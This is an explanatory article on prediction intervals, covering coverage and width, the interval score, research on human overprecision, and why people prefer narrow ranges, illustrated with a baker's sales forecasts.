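# How people misread prediction intervals, and how AI forecasting assistants should present ranges

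## What a prediction interval says

A prediction interval is a range that a forecaster expects to contain a future number with a stated probability. If a baker says she expects to sell 100 loaves next Saturday, she has made a point forecast, which is a single number. If she says there is a 90% chance of selling between 80 and 120, she has given a prediction interval. The interval shows how far from 100 sales could plausibly land, which the point forecast leaves out even if she has the same range in mind.

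That matters because somebody has to decide how many loaves to bake. Chatfield (1998), in *Prediction Intervals*, describes a sales manager who asks for a single target figure because a range is harder to deal with. The manager still has to choose how much to make, and risks unsold stock if the figure is too high and lost sales if it is too low. A range shows how large those risks might be, but only if it reflects the real uncertainty, and people tend to make their ranges too narrow.

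The 90% in the baker's forecast is its stated coverage, the probability the forecaster attaches to the interval. Observed coverage is the share of a forecaster's intervals that contain the true value, counted once the outcomes are known. If the baker gives a 90% range every Saturday for two years and sales fall inside it on 78 of the 104 Saturdays, observed coverage is 75%, so the ranges were too narrow for 90% coverage. A forecaster is calibrated when observed and stated coverage agree over many forecasts. Width is the distance between an interval's two limits, which is 40 loaves in the baker's forecast.

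The limits are usually quantiles. A quantile is the value below which the outcome falls with a given probability. If a baker's forecast gives a 5% chance of selling fewer than 80 loaves, 80 is the 0.05 quantile, or 5th percentile. If 120 is the 95th percentile, the range from 80 to 120 leaves a 5% chance at each end, and statisticians call it equal-tailed. *Scoring Interval Forecasts* (Brehmer and Gneiting, 2020) compares this kind of range with the shortest interval, the narrowest range that still has a 90% chance of containing the outcome. The two are the same for a symmetrical forecast with one peak. For a lopsided forecast, such as one for a repair bill that is usually small but occasionally enormous, the shortest interval sits lower and leaves most of the remaining 10% above its upper limit. Someone budgeting for the repair would want to know which kind of range they had.

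### Prediction, confidence and credible intervals

Prediction intervals are easy to mix up with confidence intervals, which look the same on the page. A confidence interval is a range for a fixed unknown quantity, such as an average. The two kinds of interval can differ greatly in width.

Suppose the baker has records for 100 past Saturdays, with average sales of 100 loaves and a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 12. Suppose also that sales vary independently from one Saturday to the next and follow a bell curve. The standard error, which measures how precisely the baker knows the long-run average, is 12 divided by the square root of 100, or 1.2 loaves. For a sample of this size, a 90% confidence interval for the average extends 1.66 standard errors on each side, so it runs from 98 to 102 loaves.

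A forecast for next Saturday must also allow for the ordinary scatter from one Saturday to the next, which would remain even if the baker knew the long-run average exactly. Combining that scatter with the small uncertainty about the average gives the forecast error a standard deviation of 12 × √(1 + 1/100), or about 12.06. Multiplying this by 1.66 gives a margin of about 20, so the 90% prediction interval runs from 80 to 120. It is ten times as wide as the 90% confidence interval calculated from the same records. In *Prediction Interval*, Weisstein explains that a prediction interval accounts for both uncertainty in the estimated parameters and the random variation of the future observation.

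Even with 10,000 Saturdays on record, the prediction interval would stay at roughly 80 to 120 loaves, while the confidence interval would shrink to less than half a loaf wide. A baker who used 98 to 102 as the forecast for each coming Saturday would be right only about one week in seven.

The percentage also means something different in the two cases. For a confidence interval, it describes the procedure. Over many repeated samples, about 90% of the 90% intervals calculated this way would contain the true average. People instead read it as the chance that one particular interval contains the truth. In *Are confidence intervals better termed "uncertainty intervals"?*, Gelman and Greenland (2019) disagree about what to call these intervals, but both complain that the current name encourages this misreading.

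A 90% Bayesian credible interval does have a 90% probability of containing the average, given the data and the probabilities the analyst assigned to the average beforehand. If the baker started with only vague ideas, this interval would also be near 98 to 102. Because it is a range for the average, a Bayesian forecasting next Saturday must also account for how much Saturdays vary, which gives a prediction interval near 80 to 120.

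The documentation for sktime, a forecasting software library, lists these mix-ups as common in both the literature and the software. Inconsistent terms add to the confusion. Some forecasting textbooks call prediction intervals "confidence intervals", and many psychology papers use that term for any range with a stated probability.

Greenland also objects that the percentage stated for a confidence interval takes no account of biased data or a wrong model. The same objection applies to prediction intervals. Chatfield reports that in practice more than 5% of future values typically fall outside statistical 95% intervals, partly because analysts search for the best-fitting model and then calculate as if they had known all along that it was true. In one of his examples, ten plausible economic models forecast the 1990 oil price from data up to 1980. Their forecasts were often very different, and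 none of their intervals contained the actual price. By one estimate, only about 20% of the uncertainty was about the future given the chosen model, which is normally the only part analysts count. So stated coverage is a claim by the forecaster, and it can be wrong even when a computer calculated the interval.

### Why width needs a percentage beside it

A range of 40 loaves is neither wide nor narrow until one knows the probability attached to it. For a bell-shaped forecast, the 50% interval reaches 0.67 standard deviations each side of the centre, the 80% interval 1.28 and the 95% interval 1.96. Hyndman and Athanasopoulos, in the textbook section *Prediction intervals*, work through a simple forecast of the Dow Jones share index: the next value will equal the last one, 3830, and past errors of this method have a standard deviation of 22 points. With their multipliers, that one forecast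 yields all of these ranges:

| Stated coverage | Standard deviations each side | Range for the next value | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.67 | 3815 to 3845 | 30 |
| 80% | 1.28 | 3802 to 3858 | 56 |
| 90% | 1.64 | 3794 to 3866 | 72 |
| 95% | 1.96 | 3787 to 3873 | 86 |

The forecaster knows exactly as much in the bottom row as in the top one, yet the range is almost three times as wide.

Two forecasts can also have nearly the same range when one is less certain than the other. Forecasts further ahead are less certain, but Hyndman and Athanasopoulos's 80% interval for the value after next, 3790 to 3870, is nearly the same as their 95% interval for the next value. Without the percentages, nobody could tell the fairly safe forecast for one step ahead from the riskier forecast for two. Anyone who ranks forecasters by the width of their ranges without checking the percentages may only be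 ranking the percentages.

The choice of percentage is partly a matter of taste. The economist Clive Granger suggested 50%, because ranges at that level are less affected by a few extreme values or by failures of the model's assumptions. Chatfield dislikes that such a range misses the outcome half the time. But he concedes that realistic 95% intervals can be too embarrassingly wide to be of much practical use, and he settles on 90%, or perhaps 80%.

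### Judging a forecaster's ranges

If the baker says 80 to 120 and sells 125, the forecast wasn't necessarily bad. A calibrated forecaster who gives 90% ranges should miss one time in ten, and this may have been one of those times. A single hit doesn't show that a forecaster is calibrated either, because one whose ranges are usually too narrow will still be right much of the time.

It takes a surprising number of forecasts to tell a calibrated baker from an overconfident one. If a second baker's "90%" ranges contain the outcome only 75% of the time, that baker still has about a 24% chance of scoring nine or ten hits in ten independent forecasts, which would look respectable. Over 100 forecasts, a calibrated baker's observed coverage will usually fall between 84% and 96%, so a result near 75% stands out.

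Even a long record of good coverage does not show that forecasts are useful, because coverage is easy to get. Qin and Andriushchenko (2026) point out in *QuantSightBench*, a test of AI systems that forecast numbers with ranges, that a system which always answered "minus infinity to plus infinity" would have perfect coverage. Checking for exactly 90% does not solve this. A baker could forecast between zero and a billion loaves for nine Saturdays, then between one and two loaves for the tenth, and finish with observed coverage of 90%. The forecasts would have no informativeness, meaning that they would not narrow down the possible outcomes.

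What is needed is a measure that counts width and misses together. The usual one is the interval score, which Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, trace back to work by Dunsmore in 1968 and Winkler in 1972. Write l for the lower limit, u for the upper limit, y for the outcome, and α for the probability left outside the range, so that α is 0.1 for a 90% interval. Then

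**interval score = (u − l) + (2/α) × max(l − y, 0) + (2/α) × max(y − u, 0)**

and lower is better. The first term is the width. The second is a penalty if the outcome falls below the range, the third a penalty if it falls above, and both grow with the size of the miss. At 90%, 2/α is 20, so every loaf by which the range misses costs as much as 20 loaves of extra width.

Two 90% forecasts for the same Saturday might be 80 to 120 and 60 to 140. If the baker sells 110 loaves, both ranges contain the outcome and each score equals the range's width, 40 for the narrow range and 80 for the wide one. If the baker sells 125, the narrow range misses by 5 and scores 40 + 20 × 5 = 140, while the wide range still scores 80. The narrow range scores better as long as it misses by less than 2 loaves. Here too, one Saturday is very little evidence, so forecasters have to compare average scores over many outcomes.

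The penalty for a miss is also smaller when the stated coverage is lower. If both forecasts had been labeled 50%, the multiplier would have been 4, and the narrow range would have scored 60 on the day of the miss, still better than the wide range's 80.

The factor of 2/α makes the score proper. A scoring rule is proper if no report gives forecasters a better expected score, judged by their own beliefs, than reporting those beliefs honestly. It is strictly proper if every other report has a worse expected score. Suppose the baker raises the upper limit by one loaf. The extra width always adds 1 point to the score, but the penalty for missing falls by 20 points if sales turn out to be above the new limit. Raising the limit therefore improves the expected score only while the baker thinks the chance of such sales is greater than 5%. The same reasoning holds for the lower limit, so the best range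 to report runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile of what the baker believes, which is the honest equal-tailed 90% interval.

If the baker believes in a bell-shaped forecast centred on 100 with a standard deviation of 12, a range of 80 to 120, which is almost exactly the honest range, has an expected score of about 50. A narrower range of 90 to 110 has a worse expected score, at about 74, and so does a wider range of 60 to 140, at about 80.

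There are other proper scores for equal-tailed intervals, but Brehmer and Gneiting proved that essentially only this formula meets two modest requirements. Misses above and below must count alike, and adding the same amount to every number must leave the score unchanged. They also showed that no proper score exists for the shortest interval in most practical settings, which is a good reason to ask forecasters for quantiles instead.

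A simulation by Gneiting and Raftery shows why coverage and average width together are not enough to judge prediction intervals. They generated a series that is calm at some times and volatile at others, and made 100,000 forecasts with each of three methods. All three had observed coverage within a tenth of a percentage point of the stated 95%. The first method gave wider ranges in volatile periods and had an average width of 4.00. The second always gave the same range, with a width of 5.45. The third aimed for the smallest possible average width and got it down to 3.79. The first method had the best interval score, 9.55, compared with 10.64 for the third and 16.09 for the second. The third method kept its average width low by shrinking its range to a single point when the series was most volatile, so its ranges were least useful when a user would most have needed them.

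Real forecasts can produce similar surprises. *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (Bracher, Ray and colleagues, 2021) compared two statistical models that predicted US flu activity one week ahead in the 2016/17 season. The 80% intervals contained 88% of the outcomes for the first model and all of them for the second. The second model was less well calibrated, but it got the better score because its ranges were about as wide on average as the first model's and it was penalized less for misses.

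A practical drawback of the interval score is that it is in the units of the forecast. This doesn't matter to a baker who forecasts only loaves, but in a test that mixes percentages with quantities in the hundreds of thousands, the large numbers would dominate the overall score. Qin and Andriushchenko avoid this by taking logarithms of the limits and the outcome before scoring, so that a miss counts relative to the size of the number. The score remains proper.

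## Why people's own ranges are too narrow

The interval score rewards forecasters for reporting the range they believe in, but that range will still be too narrow if they are too certain. When people give 90% ranges, the true value typically falls inside only about half the time. Psychologists use the term "overprecision" for giving intervals too narrow for their stated coverage.

A range that is too narrow can be expensive. McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv (2008), in *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, retell the case of a large US manufacturer that asked its marketing staff for a range of likely sales so that it could plan a new factory. The range was too narrow, and the factory could not keep up with demand.

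### Overprecision and other kinds of overconfidence

Moore and Healy (2008), in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, separate overprecision from two other errors that are also often called overconfidence. A student who thinks she got five quiz questions right when she got three has overestimated her performance. If she thinks she came top of the class when half the class beat her, she has ranked herself too high. Overprecision is being too sure of an estimate, whether the estimate is too high or too low. Suppose 100 students are each at least 90% sure that they scored below 5, and 20 of them scored above 5. As a group they are overprecise, even though many of them underestimated their scores.

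On hard tests, people tend to overestimate their own scores but believe they did worse than others. On easy tests, they tend to underestimate their scores but believe they did better than others. Overprecision is more persistent than either of these errors. In earlier studies that Moore and Healy review, changing how the question was asked changed how overprecise people were, but did not make them underprecise.

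One reason to study overprecision with ranges is that one popular kind of test doesn't separate it from overestimation. In that test, people answer a question such as whether absinthe is a liqueur or a precious stone, then say how likely they are to be right. Anyone who is too sure of the answer has also overestimated their own performance.

### How often the ranges miss

In a 1969 paper on training people to assess probabilities, Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa reported that people's ranges were too narrow. They asked participants to estimate the 25th and 75th percentiles of unknown quantities. Half of the true values should have fallen between the two estimates, but only a third did. The size of the error varied a good deal between people and between questions, so telling everyone to widen their ranges would not have fixed it.

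Later researchers have mostly asked people for 90% ranges around facts such as the length of the Nile. According to McKenzie and colleagues, these ranges usually contain the truth between 30% and 60% of the time.

Soll and Klayman (2004) worked out how wide people's ranges should have been, given how much they knew, and found that some were only 40% that wide. For the baker whose calibrated 90% range is 80 to 120 loaves, a range that narrow would be 92 to 108, and it would contain Saturday's sales about half the time.

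Inconsistent widths can also lower coverage. If the baker's range were 20 loaves wide one week and 60 the next, the average width would be the correct 40. But the narrow ranges would contain the outcome 59% of the time and the wide ones 99%, for an overall coverage of 79%. The wide ranges gain fewer hits than the narrow ones lose. Soll and Klayman found that such inconsistency can contribute to overprecision, but that the main cause is ranges that are generally too narrow.

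They also found that people who gave the two limits of a range separately were somewhat less overprecise than people who gave a single 80% range. The first group gave one number with a 90% chance that the truth was above it and another with a 90% chance that the truth was below it, which is logically the same as giving an 80% range.

Professionals often do no better, even in their own fields. Russo and Schoemaker questioned people in advertising, petroleum and money management, among other fields. McKenzie and colleagues report that these people's 90% and 95% ranges typically contained the answer 40% to 60% of the time. Önkal and colleagues asked currency professionals and well-informed amateurs to forecast exchange rates a day and a week ahead. The professionals tended to make better point forecasts, but both groups' 90% ranges contained the outcome only 40% to 56% of the time.

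Auditors did much better in a study by Tomassini and colleagues. The auditors' 98% ranges for account balances contained the correct figure 93% of the time, and their 50% and 80% ranges tended to be too wide. But the researchers had first given them detailed training in probability, so it is hard to attribute the result to their experience as auditors.

### What experts' ranges are good for

McKenzie and colleagues tested how knowledge affects people's ranges. They asked 92 students at the University of California, San Diego, and 43 information technology (IT) professionals to give 90% ranges for the same 40 questions. Half the questions were about the university and half about the IT industry, so each group was expert on one half and novice on the other. This kept other differences between the groups, such as age, from being mistaken for effects of expertise.

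On questions with percentages as answers, the experts' ranges contained the truth 44% of the time and the novices' 41%, a difference that could easily be chance. The midpoints of the experts' ranges were closer to the truth, but their ranges were also narrower, which roughly cancelled that advantage.

On questions about quantities, the experts' ranges were again centered closer to the true answers but were no narrower than the students'. They contained the true answer somewhat more often, 43% of the time compared with 36% for the students. McKenzie and colleagues suspect that the students struggled with the size of the IT answers, which averaged 27 billion.

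So an expert's range is worth asking for, but not because of the "90%" attached to it. People don't seem to know this. When McKenzie and colleagues asked another 136 students to predict the results for the percentage questions, the students correctly expected experts' ranges to be narrower and closer to the truth. They also expected experts' ranges to contain the truth 75% of the time and novices' ranges 48% of the time. Their estimate was roughly right for novices but far too high for experts.

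### Three explanations

One explanation is that people judge from too few examples. Juslin, Winman and Hansson proposed this in 2007 as the naive sampling model, which Kaesler, Welsh and Semmler (2016) describe in *Predicting Overprecision in Range Estimation*. Someone asked for an 80% range for the population of Nigeria might recall the populations of a few other African countries and choose limits that cover 80% of them. A few examples usually vary less than the full set they come from, so the range is too narrow.

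A simple calculation shows how large this effect could be. Suppose a person recalls n values at random from the right distribution and cautiously uses the whole span from the lowest to the highest as their range. On average, the chance that this range contains a new value is (n − 1)/(n + 1). That is 60% for four values and 75% for seven. Reaching 90% takes 19 values, far more than most people can hold in mind at once.

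This would also explain the experts' results on the percentage questions. The formula depends only on how many values a person recalls, not on how spread out they are. An expert's examples may cluster more tightly around the truth, which makes the range narrower and centers it closer to the right answer. But if the expert can't keep more examples in mind, coverage stays the same.

If the model is right, people with better short-term memory should give wider ranges and be less overprecise. The evidence is mixed. Hansson, Juslin and Winman (2008) taught people facts about fictitious companies and then asked them for ranges. Those with better short-term memory were less overprecise, but the variety of values people had stored in long-term memory was a stronger predictor. The half of participants whose correctly recalled values varied least were almost twice as overprecise as the other half.

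Kaesler and colleagues asked 49 people general knowledge questions, and their 80% ranges contained the answer only about 30% of the time. Memory span did not significantly predict how wide people's ranges were or how often they contained the answer. The paper describes the slight relationship with width as the opposite of what the model predicts, but by the paper's own scoring, people with better memories gave slightly wider ranges, which matches the prediction. With only 49 people, the study could easily have missed a modest effect.

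Tversky and Kahneman had earlier attributed narrow ranges to anchoring. They argued that people start from a best guess, move outward from it to set each limit, and stop too soon. If so, having people settle on a guess first should make their ranges narrower.

The usual evidence for anchoring comes from experiments that supply a starting number. In an example that Block and Harper (1991) discuss, people who had first seen the number 10 gave estimates of around 25, while those who had seen 65 gave estimates of around 45. Block and Harper object that this only shows a supplied number can pull a point estimate towards it. People may not anchor in the same way on a number they thought of themselves, or when they are setting a range. The benefit of asking for each limit separately doesn't prove that people anchor on their best guess either. Asking this way might reduce the influence of that guess,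 or it might just make people search their memories a second time.

The third explanation is that people feel roughly the right amount of doubt but don't know how to turn it into a width. If so, asking them for a different percentage should make little difference to the range they give. For a bell-shaped forecast, a 98% range should be nearly three and a half times as wide as a 50% range. Teigen and Jørgensen found that people make the two about equally wide, as Moore and Schatz (2020) report in *Overprecision increases subsequent surprise*.

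It also predicts, correctly, that people are less than 90% sure of their own 90% ranges. McKenzie and colleagues note that when researchers ask people how many of their ranges contain the truth, the answer usually falls between the stated coverage and the observed coverage. People are therefore overconfident, but less so than their ranges suggest.

That result helps to separate this explanation from the naive sampling model. Under that model, someone who chose a range to cover 90% of a few remembered examples should feel 90% sure of it if they still have only those examples in mind. Feeling less sure suggests trouble with widths, unless the second question brings new examples to mind.

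Ranges that are too wide provide a further clue. Moore and Schatz asked people for 50% ranges for the weights of strangers in photographs and for the numbers on bingo balls about to be drawn. The ranges contained the right weight 69% of the time and the right bingo number 66% of the time. The balls were numbered from 1 to 100, so any range covering 50 numbers would have been exactly right. Nobody needed to remember anything, so too few examples can't explain that error. A habit of giving much the same range whatever the percentage could explain it, because such ranges would look too cautious at 50% and overconfident at 90%.

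But that can't be the full explanation, because Alpert and Raiffa's 50% ranges were far too narrow. On hard factual questions, people seem to underestimate how far off they could be, as well as misjudging what the percentage requires. Of the three explanations, the width problem has the most direct evidence, the sampling model is a plausible account of the rest, and anchoring on one's own best guess has less support. People may also keep their ranges narrow on purpose, in a reasonable attempt to be informative, as the next section discusses.

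### Asking in a different way

If the trouble lies in producing ranges, people should do better at judging a range they are given. The sampling model gives a reason to expect this. If a range contains 60% of the possible values, then on average 60% of a small random sample will fall inside it, so even a few examples give an unbiased estimate of the share it contains.

Haran, Moore and Morewedge (2010), in *A simple remedy for overprecision in judgment*, review experiments in which one group drew 90% ranges and a second group judged those ranges to have less than a 90% chance of containing the answer. Winman, Hansson and Juslin (2004) turned this into a procedure. A person sees a range and estimates the chance that it contains the answer. If the estimate is above the target probability, the next range is narrower, and if it is below, the next one is wider, until the estimate matches the target.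 The final ranges were less overprecise than ones people drew themselves, but the improvement vanished when people went back to drawing their own.

In a simpler version, experts give a realistic range with no percentage attached and then say how confident they are in it. *How To Survey Confidence*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, quotes a study in which this method produced 80% ranges that contained the answer 68% of the time. The researchers called that a substantial improvement on earlier studies.

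Haran and colleagues went further by dividing all the possible values into bins and having people give each bin a probability, with the probabilities adding up to 100%. A baker might give 5% to sales below 80 loaves, 15% to 80–89, 30% to 90–99, 30% to 100–109, 15% to 110–119 and 5% to 120 or more. A program starts with the most likely bin and adds neighbouring bins, or part of one, until the total reaches 90%. The baker's 90% range would be 80 to 119 loaves.

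In three experiments, ranges from bins contained the answer more often than 90% ranges that people drew directly:

| Question | Participants | Coverage of drawn ranges | Coverage of ranges from bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature in Pittsburgh a month ahead | 103 | 74% | 88% |
| Temperature in Washington, DC a month ahead | 116 | 29% | 74% |
| Years in which US presidents were first elected | 334 | 54% | 77% |

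For the presidents, the ranges from bins did better because they were twice as wide, at 36 years on average against 18. Ranges from bins were not centred any closer to the truth. People who had already used the bins also drew wider ranges for other presidents, at 21 years compared with 16 for those who drew ranges before using the bins. Haran and colleagues took this as a sign that the bins had changed how people think.

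The 88% in Pittsburgh is weaker evidence of good calibration than it seems, because all 103 people were forecasting the same few days, when the temperature was between 67°F and 73°F. One cold snap could have made most of them wrong at once. The comparison between methods is still fair, since everyone used both on the same days. The questions about presidents tested calibration better because the election years were spread across the century, and on those questions the bins still fell 13 points short of 90%.

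In the Washington experiment, smaller bins also led people to give narrower ranges, although bin size shouldn't affect what they believe about the weather. People with ten bins gave some probability to about four of them. People with twenty used about six, but would have needed about eight to cover the same range.

Hu and Simmons (2022), in *Does Constructing A Belief Distribution Truly Reduce Overconfidence?*, suspected that bins widen people's ranges without making them any less sure. People who see a row of empty boxes may feel they should put something in most of them, even for outcomes they think impossible. Hu and Simmons ran ten studies in which people predicted sports results or other people's preferences. Only some participants filled in bins, but all of them then answered the same questions about how confident they were in their predictions.

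Filling in the bins with probabilities usually made people more confident, and they were already too confident. In one study of American football scores, people gave their guesses about a 60% chance of being within five points, but only 38% were. In two basketball studies, people who filled in bins were about 5 percentage points more confident that their guesses were nearly right than people who didn't. The effect appeared whether people guessed before or after filling in the bins. Ticking the outcomes that seemed possible had no significant effect in the two basketball studies, so the increase seems to come from assigning the probabilities.

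Among people in the basketball studies who did both tasks, more than 60% gave some probability to outcomes they had not marked as possible one page earlier. This fits the suspicion about empty boxes, though a person might reasonably leave a remote outcome unmarked and still give it 1%.

In most of the studies where they could check, Hu and Simmons also found that bins produced wider ranges, which supports that part of the original finding. In a separate test, they could not reproduce the effect on ranges that people drew afterwards. Using bins is therefore a good way to get a range that contains the outcome more often, but it doesn't reliably make people more cautious.

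### Whether people learn from their misses

People who are right half as often as they expect should often be surprised, and should learn from it. Moore and Schatz tested this, first by asking 446 people to guess the weights of five strangers from photographs. On average, participants thought they had a 66% chance of being within ten pounds, but they were right 36% of the time. After seeing each answer, they rated their surprise from 0 to 100, averaging 61 when they were wrong and 29 when they were right. The more confident they had been, the more surprised they were to be wrong.

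Whether surprise makes people more careful is less clear. In the second study, surprise did not lower people's confidence on the next question. In the third study it did. Average confidence fell from 60% to 53% over 20 rounds, close to the 50% of answers that were right. But people in that study were told the answer right after each guess, which rarely happens outside a laboratory. Someone who gives a range for next year's sales must wait a year to see one result, and would need many more results to learn that their ranges are too narrow.

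The link between confidence and surprise also nearly disappeared when Moore and Schatz measured confidence by the width of people's ranges. People with narrow ranges were not reliably more surprised by a miss. Those with wider ranges even tended to report more confidence. Moore and Schatz call this contradictory, but it may not be, because one of their questions asked how confident people were that the number would fall "within this range", and anyone should be more confident of a wider range. As Moore and Schatz point out, a miss is also more surprising when the range was wide, and this could hide the effect they were looking for.

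### Reading someone else's range

Setting their own ranges too narrow could affect how people read other people's forecasts. A baker who would have said 92 to 108 loaves may find a calibrated forecast of 80 to 120 excessive because it is two and a half times as wide as hers. She might conclude that the forecaster doesn't know much, even though her own range would miss in about half of all weeks.

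None of the experiments above tests this directly, because none compares the ranges people draw with their reactions to a calibrated range from someone else. The closest evidence is Yaniv and Foster's work from the 1990s, which Kaesler and colleagues describe. Yaniv and Foster's participants gave 95% ranges that missed the true value far too often. When they learned how much wider the ranges would have to be, they said that ranges that wide would be useless to the person receiving them.

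But those participants were judging their own widened ranges, and they objected that the ranges were useless, not that they were wider than the facts justified. A direct test would be to ask people for a 90% range, show them a calibrated one for the same quantity, and see whether those who gave the narrowest ranges were the most likely to call it too wide.

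## Why people prefer narrow ranges

Suppose one forecaster tells the baker to expect between 95 and 105 sales next Saturday, and another says between 60 and 140. Many people would prefer the first forecast, although the second is far more likely to be right. A baker who thought both forecasters were equally well informed might still want the narrow range because it is easier to plan around. The next section covers the separate belief that the forecaster who gives the narrower range knows more.

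Experiments don't always separate people's liking for a forecast from their opinion of the forecaster. In *Judgement, Graininess and Categories*, Yaniv and Foster (1990) asked people to imagine being a senator whose two aides had each estimated a figure. People then said which aide they would rather consult in future, so their answers reflect both.

### Accuracy against informativeness

Yaniv and Foster asked people to rank estimates in a study reported in *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty* (1995). In one example, which they retell in *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation* (1997), people compared two estimates of how many countries belonged to the United Nations in 1987, 140 to 150 and 50 to 300, and learned that the right answer was 159. About 90% thought the narrow range was better, although only the wide one contained the answer.

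Yaniv and Foster's explanation is that people want an estimate to be informative as well as accurate, and will give up some of one to get more of the other. Their formula for how bad a range seems, once people know the answer, is

**L = |t − m| / g + α × ln(g)**

where t is the true value, m is the midpoint of the range and g is its width. The first part is the error compared with the width, so an error of 10 counts for more if the forecaster claimed to be precise. The second part is a penalty for width. It uses the natural logarithm, so going from 10 to 20 costs as much as going from 100 to 200. The weight α sets how much people care about informativeness, and Yaniv and Foster put it at 0.74. For the United Nations question, the formula gives:

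| | 140 to 150 | 50 to 300 |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from midpoint to 159 | 14 | 16 |
| Width | 10 | 250 |
| Error divided by width | 1.40 | 0.06 |
| Penalty for width | 1.70 | 4.09 |
| L (lower is better) | 3.10 | 4.15 |

The narrow range does much worse on accuracy, but its advantage in width more than makes up for that.

The narrow range in this example also has the closer midpoint, so someone who ignored width and judged only by midpoint would have made the same choice.

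Isengildina and Mattos (2015), in *Accuracy-Informativeness Tradeoff for Interval Forecast Comparison*, separated the effect of width from that of error. They asked 39 students how much they would pay for various forecasts of a share price, and varied both the ranges and the share price. When relative error and whether the range contained the share price were held constant, each extra dollar of width lowered what students would pay by about $2.46. People therefore seem to dislike width itself, though the study was small and the payments were hypothetical.

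The students would also pay about $4 more for a range that contained the price, which Yaniv and Foster's formula doesn't predict. The formula scores a near miss almost as well as a hit, and sometimes better. If a range's midpoint is 10 loaves from the true value, the width with the best score is 13.5 loaves, which is too narrow to include that value. In *Understanding People's Preferences for Predictions*, Dietvorst found that people also care a lot about whether a single-number prediction is exactly right. According to INFORMS's *People Care More About Being Right Than Avoiding Mistakes, New Study Finds*, satisfaction fell sharply between a perfect prediction and a slightly wrong one, and much less as errors grew from there.

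Even so, the formula is surprisingly good at predicting the ranges people give. For a forecaster with accurate, bell-shaped beliefs, the range with the best expected score under the formula is about 1.08 standard deviations wide. For the baker, that is about 94 to 106 loaves, which would contain the outcome 41% of the time. When Yaniv and Foster asked 43 people for 95% ranges on 42 general knowledge questions, the ranges contained the answer 43% of the time. The close match may be partly luck, since people's real beliefs are less accurate and less neatly bell-shaped. Still, people who gave the kind of range others like to receive would look badly overprecise, even if they knew exactly how uncertain they were.

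### When the narrow miss is the better forecast

Preferring a range that missed is not necessarily a mistake. If both United Nations estimates had been 90% ranges, the interval score would also have favoured the narrow one. It missed by 9, so it would have scored 10 + 20 × 9 = 190, against 250 for the wide range. At 95% the penalty for a miss doubles, and the narrow range would have scored worse, at 370 against 250. Nobody told the participants what percentage went with either range, so the question had no right answer.

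Craig McKenzie and Marsha Amin reported in 2002 that people sometimes prefer a bold prediction that turns out wrong to a safe one that turns out right. They asked students to imagine two classmates predicting the height of the next person to enter the room. One said the person would be under 6 feet 8 inches, and the other said over. The person was 6 feet 7. Of the students who only had to choose the better predictor, 56% chose the one who was wrong. Almost 40% of those who also had to explain their choice did the same.

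The students did take the result into account, since few chose the wrong predictor when the dividing line was 5 feet 8 and the person was 5 feet 7. In a second experiment, an earthquake of magnitude 5.9 struck a place where only one earthquake in a thousand is larger than 6.0. Again, more than half of the people who didn't have to explain themselves favoured the theory that had predicted an earthquake above 6.0.

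McKenzie and Amin showed that this can be good reasoning. Hardly any earthquakes there exceed 6.0, so a theory that predicts a smaller one rules out very little. Such a theory might put the magnitude at about 2, which would make 5.9 very unlikely. A theory that predicts more than 6.0 probably puts the magnitude only a little higher, so 5.9 is close to its prediction. The result better supports the theory that gave it more probability, even if it fell on the wrong side of that theory's 6.0 cutoff.

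The same reasoning can apply to ranges. In one of Yaniv and Foster's questions, the aides estimated US federal spending on education in 1987. One said $20 billion to $40 billion and the other said $18 billion to $20 billion. The answer was $22.5 billion, yet most people preferred the second aide. McKenzie and Amin suggested treating each range as having a 42% chance of containing the truth, which is roughly how often people's ranges do. If both forecasts are bell-shaped, the narrow one then gives about 1.7 times as much probability as the wide one to values very close to $22.5 billion.

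That conclusion depends on the percentage attached to the ranges, though. With 50% ranges instead, the wide forecast does better, and with 90% ranges it does much better. So a person who sees two ranges with no percentages may be right to prefer the narrow one that missed, but someone who sees "90%" beside both should prefer the wide one. McKenzie and Amin thought Yaniv and Foster's simpler trade-off might be a workable shortcut to much the same judgments, and didn't claim that people do these calculations.

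### Narrow ranges as sensible guesses

If listeners like narrow ranges, speakers have a reason to give them. Yaniv and Foster point out that a speaker gets credit for being informative straight away, but gets credit for being accurate only once the answer is known. A forecast of 2% to 20% inflation will probably turn out to be correct, but it will disappoint whoever asked for it.

Dorst and Mandelkern (2021), in *Good Guesses*, develop this idea into a general theory of how people answer questions when they aren't sure. Their argument about ranges goes like this:

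1. When people are unsure of an answer, they guess, and a good guess balances the chance of being true against how informative it is.
2. A guess is informative to the extent that it rules out other answers to the question. Suppose Joe has a 45% chance of winning an election, Don 35% and Ron 20%. "Joe" and "Joe or Don" are both reasonable guesses, since the second is safer but rules out less. "Don" is a strange guess because it is no more informative than "Joe" and less likely to be true.
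3. When the question asks for a range, a narrower answer rules out more. If the possible answers for the UK's population are ten bands of 10 million people, "60 to 80 million" rules out eight of them and "50 to 100 million" only five.
4. Almost every question people meet in daily life asks for a guess of this kind. Requests for a 90% range are rare, so people respond to one as if it were an ordinary question.
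5. People will therefore give ranges that are too narrow for 90%, even if their underlying beliefs are calibrated.
6. The habit is sensible, because it works well nearly everywhere outside the laboratory. A dinner guest who says "around 5:30" is more helpful than one who says "between 5 and 8".

The argument fits several findings in the previous section. It explains why people give similar ranges whatever the percentage, since they pay little attention to the percentage. It also explains why people do better when they give each limit separately. When the question is only which number has a 95% chance of being below the truth, a lower limit of 60 million is no more informative than one of 50 million. Yaniv and Foster's own results also fit. They asked one group for 95% ranges and told another to answer as if a friend had asked in casual conversation, and the first group's ranges were not significantly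 wider.

But the wish to be informative can't explain all of the misses. Dorst and Mandelkern cite a study in which people gave ten 90% ranges and then estimated, on average, that six were right. That wish could account for the difference between six and the expected nine, because people have no reason to give up accuracy when they estimate how many ranges were right. In most studies, though, about five or fewer of the ten would actually be right, and the rest of the gap looks like ordinary overconfidence.

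The argument also doesn't easily explain ranges that are too wide, such as the 50% ranges in Moore and Schatz's bingo experiment. People who wanted to be informative had good reason to choose narrower ranges, and the instructions allowed them to.

A good test would be to pay people according to the interval score, so that they earn the most on average by giving their honest 90% range. If they then gave much wider ranges, that would suggest they had been narrowing them on purpose. If they still gave narrow ranges despite the incentive, the defence would be much weaker.

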